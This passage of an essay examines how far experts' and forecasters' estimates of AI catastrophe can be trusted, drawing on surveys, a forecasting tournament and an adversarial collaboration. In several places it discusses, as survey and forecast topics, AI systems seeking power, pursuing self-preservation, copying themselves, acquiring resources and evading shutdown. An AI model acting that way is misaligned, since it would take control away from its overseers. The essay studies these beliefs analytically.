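Clinical guidelines are closer to expert opinion, because a panel of doctors interprets evidence that others collected. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be zero or larger than anything in the Cochrane review.

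Forecasts of AI catastrophe may leave more room for bias than trials do. A trial produces data, which limit what researchers can plausibly conclude. Even so, Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no comparable data, so an interest could shift the estimate a long way without anybody noticing.

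In medicine, company-funded trials can also be compared with a fairly neutral group, since Sismondo sees no reason to think that other sources of funding push results in any consistent direction. In AI, the alternative to company money is often money from a philanthropist already worried about the technology, so comparing the researchers each funds would measure only the difference between two interests.

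A drug company always wants its drug to succeed, whereas alarm about AI may help an AI company with investors but hurt it when legislators propose a ban. Nobody has shown which effect is larger for Anthropic. Until someone does, a listener has reason to give its employees' risk estimates less weight, but can't assume that their honest estimates would be lower.

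## Surveys of AI experts and their reasons

If only one small community feared an AI catastrophe, a critic could more plausibly attribute the fear to that community's reading, friendships and interests. Most AI researchers work neither for a safety nonprofit nor for a company that warns of catastrophe, so surveys of the wider field can show whether the fear extends beyond such a community, though not whether it is justified.

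### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The 5% median for AI researchers in the earlier table of estimates comes from a survey that AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the full results. The researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

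Nearly every respondent answered a question about extinction, which the software picked at random from three, and a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better than people.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
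| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task have "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first, yet its median answer was twice as high. The answers differed less than the medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more (last column) rises only from 47% to 51%, and a rise that small could be chance.

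Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. The date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

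The respondents also expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics in the 2040s or later, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. By 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in the field. This is a reason to distrust their predictions about timing, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction risk were too high or too low.

### Objections to the questions and the organisers

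Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from AI researchers soon after the results came out. One complaint was that funders linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, had supported AI Impacts. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI risk, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that money for such surveys was easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please any particular funder. Readers can check the survey themselves because AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers, so objections to the questions matter more than the complaint about funding.

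Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some of them required respondents to assume that people will one day build machines better than humans at everything. The broad question did require this, but the three about extinction did not, and the answers to those three were no lower. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. The survey results support this doubt, since only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

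Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She objected that the organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. But among those who did respond, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so hearing from more of them would have changed little.

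Another objection is that people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something tiny. In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That is a good reply to the claim that respondents wrote the wrong number, but it doesn't show that they had a stable number in mind.

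### How far non-response could move the result

Since 85% of the people contacted did not take part, the result could be badly wrong if worried researchers were keener to answer. Let *s* be the share of respondents who are worried, and suppose worried people are *r* times as likely to respond as others. Then the share of worried people among everyone contacted is

*c = s / (s + r(1 − s))*

In the next table, "worried" respondents are those who put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more; 47% of respondents to the first question did so.

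| How often worried people respond, compared with others | Share of all those contacted who are worried | Response rate, worried people | Response rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 times as often | 37% | 19% | 13% |
| Twice as often | 31% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 times as often | 23% | 31% | 10% |
| 5 times as often | 15% | 47% | 9% |

The headline median is more sensitive than these shares to who responded. On the broad question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more. If they were just 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be on the verge of falling below 5%.

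Several facts suggest that non-response bias was not large. The invitation did not mention risk, and only about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, who are unlikely to have replied out of worry. The lower response rate in Asia probably reduced the overall result slightly, since researchers who had graduated there had a median of 10%. Still, AI Impacts concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

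Even allowing for non-response, worry about AI risk is not confined to one small community. If nobody who ignored the invitation was worried, about 7% of those contacted would still put the risk at 10% or more. That is roughly 1,300 published researchers, and most of them can't be committed safety campaigners, because fewer than 300 respondents had a particular interest in safety. Similarly, in a different team's 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

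Someone who had discounted high estimates because only one community seemed worried should therefore drop that reason for discounting them. But this gives her no reason to adopt an estimate of 20%, because the typical answer outside that community was closer to 5%.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

A larger survey did not ask for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

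In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team member who sorted most of these answers concluded that human extinction is not what worries AI researchers. The 3% doesn't show this, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of false information is nearly certain could reasonably name misinformation. Many respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have thought this way. 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

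The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% worried about aligning or controlling AI, and 1% about human disempowerment. Adding these would bring the total to at most 8%.

O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a single percentage can hide that a person has no idea, but a question about the greatest worry reveals even less about how likely people think extinction is. Non-response is also a bigger problem in their survey, because they offered no payment and analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they invited.

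One survey finding helps explain the disagreement. Among researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Part of the dispute is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and researchers can disagree about that without being biased about danger.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and respondents differed, so the two results don't measure a trend. Researchers can also want a slowdown for reasons other than existential risk, such as concerns about jobs or fraud.

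### Which steps of the argument researchers accept

The 2023 survey also asked about parts of the case for catastrophe. Respondents read a summary of AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning about the Midas problem, in which an advanced system may follow people's instructions to the letter and still not give them what they wanted. 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. They were more doubtful about AI seeking power. Of eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have by 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

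Respondents were split on runaway self-improvement. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, describes the field as still divided on the question.

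Many respondents also made an indirect argument. Asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said these were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, a researcher can think that most worried people are confused without dismissing the danger.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether the sceptics are the ones who misunderstand the issue. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. About a tenth replied, 111 in all, and at most about ten of them were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

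Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems would pursue goals such as staying switched on whatever their final purpose. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

Some respondents may have known the idea without knowing its name, though, since just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of ordinary machine learning. About 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model taught in university courses.

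Field also found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The academics' average answer was 3.95 on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree", so the few safety researchers in the sample don't explain this result. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2% may think it deserves attention and also think that people who put it at 20% are exaggerating.

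Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the 15% amounts to about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so this familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Much of that correlation may be due to the safety researchers, because they know the vocabulary and study the danger.

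### Two explanations for the same answers

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, which would mean that people become more concerned when they learn the arguments. It may also be that people who are already concerned go and learn the arguments, while those who find the first one weak stop reading. The 2023 survey has the same ambiguity. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it, but Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led respondents to think about the subject.

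An invented survey of 100 researchers shows why the answers can't settle this.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Know the arguments | 14 | 6 |
| Don't know the arguments | 32 | 48 |

Of those who know the arguments, 70% are worried, compared with 40% of the others. Perhaps 40% of everyone was worried at first, 20 out of 100 people happened to read the arguments, and the arguments persuaded half of the 12 readers who had not been worried. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and 30% of the worried people read the arguments but only 11% of the unworried did. Either history would produce these numbers. Teaching everyone the arguments would raise the worried share from 46% to 70% in the first case but leave it at 46% in the second.

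Surveying the same people again a few years later would show whether the reading or the worry came first. Even then, something else could have caused both, such as making friends in the safety community.

### Randomly assigning the arguments

An experimenter can separate the explanations by randomly assigning what people read. Field tried this on a small scale, giving each respondent an extract from Russell, from the computer scientist Bill Joy, or from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid AI progress, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. With answers as varied as those Field collected, the final averages of two groups that size could differ by 0.7 points on the five-point scale by chance, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.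 None of the texts argued that the risk is small.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public. Each person estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, read either one of ten arguments for it or a control text about AI and music, and then gave a second estimate. The ten arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round of 40 people, which paired the arguments with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Including a counterargument may therefore affect estimates more than the choice of argument does.

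The appeal to expert opinion, which cited a figure of 5%, did worst of the arguments. One reader suggested that people lowered their estimates because of the figure itself, since the average estimate before reading was 24%. If so, members of the public may become less worried when they learn what AI researchers think.

At the Harvard event in the earlier table of estimates, Nate Soares gave a short talk on the case for catastrophe, and a moderator then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and the moderator wrote, reports that the audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The event was not randomised and had no control group,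 so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from hearing a persuasive speaker in person.

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers, unlike in Field's survey. But everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers were probably more worried than most people who don't know the arguments.

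Neuroscience News describes three much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants, on the different question of whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, which didn't give them arguments to examine.

A better experiment would invite AI researchers without revealing the topic, as AI Impacts did. It would randomly assign them to read the strongest case for catastrophe, the strongest case against it, both, or an unrelated text. Each side would approve its own text, so that neither could say the experimenters chose a weak one. Participants would estimate the probability of each step, and of catastrophe, before reading, immediately afterwards and again some months later. The experiment would need about 355 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference on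 a scale like Field's. The total would be about 1,400 people, half as many as AI Impacts recruited in 2023.

The most useful comparison would be between people who read both cases and people who read neither. If those who read both ended up with higher estimates, unfamiliarity has been keeping sceptics' estimates down, and a listener should give less weight to sceptics who don't know the arguments. Otherwise, she has no reason to discount them for their unfamiliarity.

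## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

Unlike a survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had participants defend their answers to people who disagreed. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts argue in online teams about threats to humanity, and paid them to persuade one another. Hadshar, who helped the institute summarise the results, counts 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

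*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides argued. Finally, each merged team could read what another had written.

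The tournament's organisers could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years, but questions about 2100 would take too long to resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they also tried paying people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. This gives participants a reason to listen to those who disagree with them, though someone can be very good at predicting other people's forecasts without knowing anything about AI.

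| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but one reader of the announcement noted that the experts' estimate of extinction from nuclear war was also about seven times the superforecasters'. Anyone who attributes the AI experts' high estimates to the oddities of the AI safety community therefore has to explain why specialists in nuclear war were proportionally just as far above the superforecasters. Many of the experts in both fields may have come from the same community, since 42% of the experts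 had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Or perhaps people who find a danger plausible are the ones who study it, or specialists know something that generalists don't.

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the dispute about AI therefore seems to come from how readily people expect disasters of any kind. This could mean the worried participants are too gloomy or the others are too complacent.

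### Why neither side moved the other

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. If two people with estimates of 0.38% and 3% respect each other's judgement equally, simple averaging would move both to about 1.7%. Keeping their original estimates makes sense only if each side had already accounted for the other's opinion or gave it almost no weight.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They say the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near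 future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

Both observations have other explanations. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should make unusual forecasts about 2100 and ordinary ones about 2024. People also often assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates of extinction risk, so a participant with a low estimate could predict the others well just by assuming that they agreed. The explanation based on a lack of embarrassing feedback about 2100 also applies to the superforecasters.

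Several participants blamed the format in their comments on the announcement. One said they had never seen a productive exchange of views in written threads where people reply at different times, and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. This participant also never felt any connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

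Dropout may also have affected the results, because 51% of the experts left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts willing to take part in such an odd exercise were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which could make them more worried about AI than experts in general. Nobody tested this suggestion, and it would better explain why the experts' estimates started high than why argument failed to lower them.

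Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute set out to test this explanation the following year, with fewer people and a single subject.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

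By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute scored the forecasts that September and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

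| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
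| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

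The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

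An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave similar results for AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Between 2021 and 2023 he collected forecasts of benchmark scores from machine learning researchers and superforecasters, and both groups underestimated the scores. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

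### Whether good forecasters' low estimates should prevail

A common argument for a low estimate is that superforecasters are the best forecasters anyone has identified, and they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Like the arguments about careers and friendships, this one is indirect, but it relies on people's strengths instead of their weaknesses. It works only if superforecasters are better than specialists at questions like this one, or at least if the more accurate participants gave lower estimates.

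The scores support neither claim. Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall and were less accurate on AI. The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. A listener who adopted 0.38% only because of the superforecasters' record no longer has that reason, but these results don't give her a reason to adopt a high estimate either, because the people who gave high estimates weren't more accurate.

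The test was also weak. It used 38 questions on many subjects, and participants' scores were close together, so it could have missed a real connection between accuracy and beliefs about AI. Most research on forecasting skill concerns political events up to two years away. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

The AI results deserve some extra weight on a question about AI. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios in the table gives about 65, but that counts one surprise four times, because all four results reflect the same advances in language models. Their geometric mean, about 2.8, is more cautious. Suppose a listener had trusted the two groups equally and so put the chance of AI extinction at 1.7%. A ratio of 2.8 raises the experts' share of her trust from 50% to 74%, and her estimate to 2.3%. Even a ratio of 65 would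 raise it only to just under the experts' 3%. Both calculations assume that people who are right about the speed of AI progress are also more likely to be right about its dangers, which nobody has shown.

One commenter on the tournament noticed that several of the most successful forecasters of recent years, including Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that their own high estimate might have made them more likely to notice the pattern.

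The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be strong evidence about who understood the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about who was right about extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

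In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. That is a conflict of interest, but its most likely effect was to give the concerned side good advocates.

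The project addressed most of the complaints about the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise their counterpart's view.

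| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

These figures are for an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move as a group in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. A fourth had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe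 to a takeover by AI, which the definition didn't count, and the sixth gave no reason.

Misunderstanding between the two sides does not explain the result well. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The concerned participants knew that sceptics doubt long chains of theory and think it very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew why an AI might seek resources whatever its goal. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and people can repeat an argument without understanding it deeply.

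This is the best available evidence on whether sceptics would become worried if they knew the case for catastrophe, a question the surveys of AI researchers could not settle. These 11 people barely changed their estimates after eighty hours of study. However, the organisers had picked them because their estimates were still low after a four-month tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than a typical sceptic who has never read the arguments. The concerned participants had gone through a similar selection over years in their own community.

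### How an event can move both sides and widen the gap

Since argument alone had not settled the disagreement, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250, most of them about events before 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it happened. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

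The next table works through an invented crux. The last row is a listener who trusts the two people equally.

| | Chance that the event happens | Estimate now | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 19 | 27 | 9.5 |
| Concerned estimate divided by sceptic's | | 20 | 10 | 20 |
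| Listener | 35% | 10.5% | 22% | 4% |

If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises from 1% to 3% and the other person's from 20% to 30%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 27, but the ratio halves from 20 to 10, so whether they have moved closer depends on the measure. Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, because the benefit is roughly proportional to them. The ratio is a better guide to how far each person's reasoning has changed.

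If the event doesn't happen, the gap falls to 9.5 points, mostly because the concerned person becomes less worried. Both expect the gap to shrink on average, the concerned person to about 18 points and the sceptic to 13.

The listener learns more than either of them. The concerned person had given the event a 50% chance and the sceptic 20%, so if it happens, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favour of the concerned person's picture of AI. The listener's trust in that picture rises from 50% to 71%, and her estimate from 10.5% to 22%. If the event doesn't happen, her trust falls to 38% and her estimate to 4%. A crux can be very useful to people who haven't taken sides, even when the two sides still disagree widely after it is resolved. The listener is again assuming that the person with the better picture of the near future also has the better picture of the danger.

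### The cruxes they found

The best real crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. Blake thought METR had a 15% chance of making such a finding and would move to 0.22% if it did. Yael thought the chance was 31.5% and would move to 30.5% if METR made the finding, or to 19.4% if it didn't. The gap between them would therefore widen from 22.7 points to 30.3 with the finding and narrow to 19.2 without it. After weighting these outcomes by a combination of the two probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expect resolving the crux to reduce the disagreement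 by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

In the next table, each figure is a separate median for its group, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group makes the finding | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
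| Three of five prominent alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold after METR's finding, but the median concerned participant's would hardly change. Some of the concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner. Others would be reassured that testers had caught it in time and that governments might respond.

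For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would entirely ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, though tribalism is also possible. A sceptic can infer that something alarming has happened if people whose reasoning she trusts become alarmed, but she wouldn't infer this from the alarm of people whose reasoning she already thinks is bad. Under either explanation, both groups were relying on judgements about people, so indirect arguments matter to them whether or not they approve of such arguments.

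AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the event in the last row has very probably happened. The sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did, which counts slightly in their favour, although the superforecasters did poorly at forecasting benchmarks. Neither group thought that this event, faster economic growth, or apps and academic articles written entirely by AI would matter much to the risk. Anyone who argues that impressive new abilities alone should convert the sceptics has therefore misunderstood what they doubt.

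However, people may not react as they predict. Participants gave most of these answers after ten minutes' thought. One question was how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

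### Agreement over a thousand years

Despite their different headline figures, the concerned and sceptical participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics pointed to important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the chance that society would choose not to deploy powerful systems.

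The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a wider range of harms. Widening the range of harms, while keeping the period to 2100, reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to 5 but increases the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the gap to 10 points. So the sceptics are far less confident that AI will go well than their figure of 0.12% suggests. One sceptic said that for them "a 1% risk is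 a high risk".

The two groups disagreed most sharply about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Sceptics thought that an AI could have any of a wide range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. Concerned participants replied that humans would be in the way of most goals, either as a threat or as occupants of useful land.

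### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the two groups disagree about much more than AI. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a cleverer species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics see the world as more resilient and that the two groups differ over how well people can coordinate.

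One participant noticed that both sides multiplied probabilities, but sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs four failures, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is 6%. If survival needs four successes on the same terms, the probability of extinction is 94%. The arithmetic is equally valid in both cases, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of list. That choice should depend on facts about AI, such as whether a system that nobody has managed to align would be harmless or dangerous.

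Describing these outlooks doesn't show which is more reliable. The institute wants to learn whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others, and whether training or personality explains the difference. Its staff noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, and some readers of a draft guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Neither trait has an obvious connection with being right about AI, so critics can't use these differences to discount either side until someone measures such a connection.

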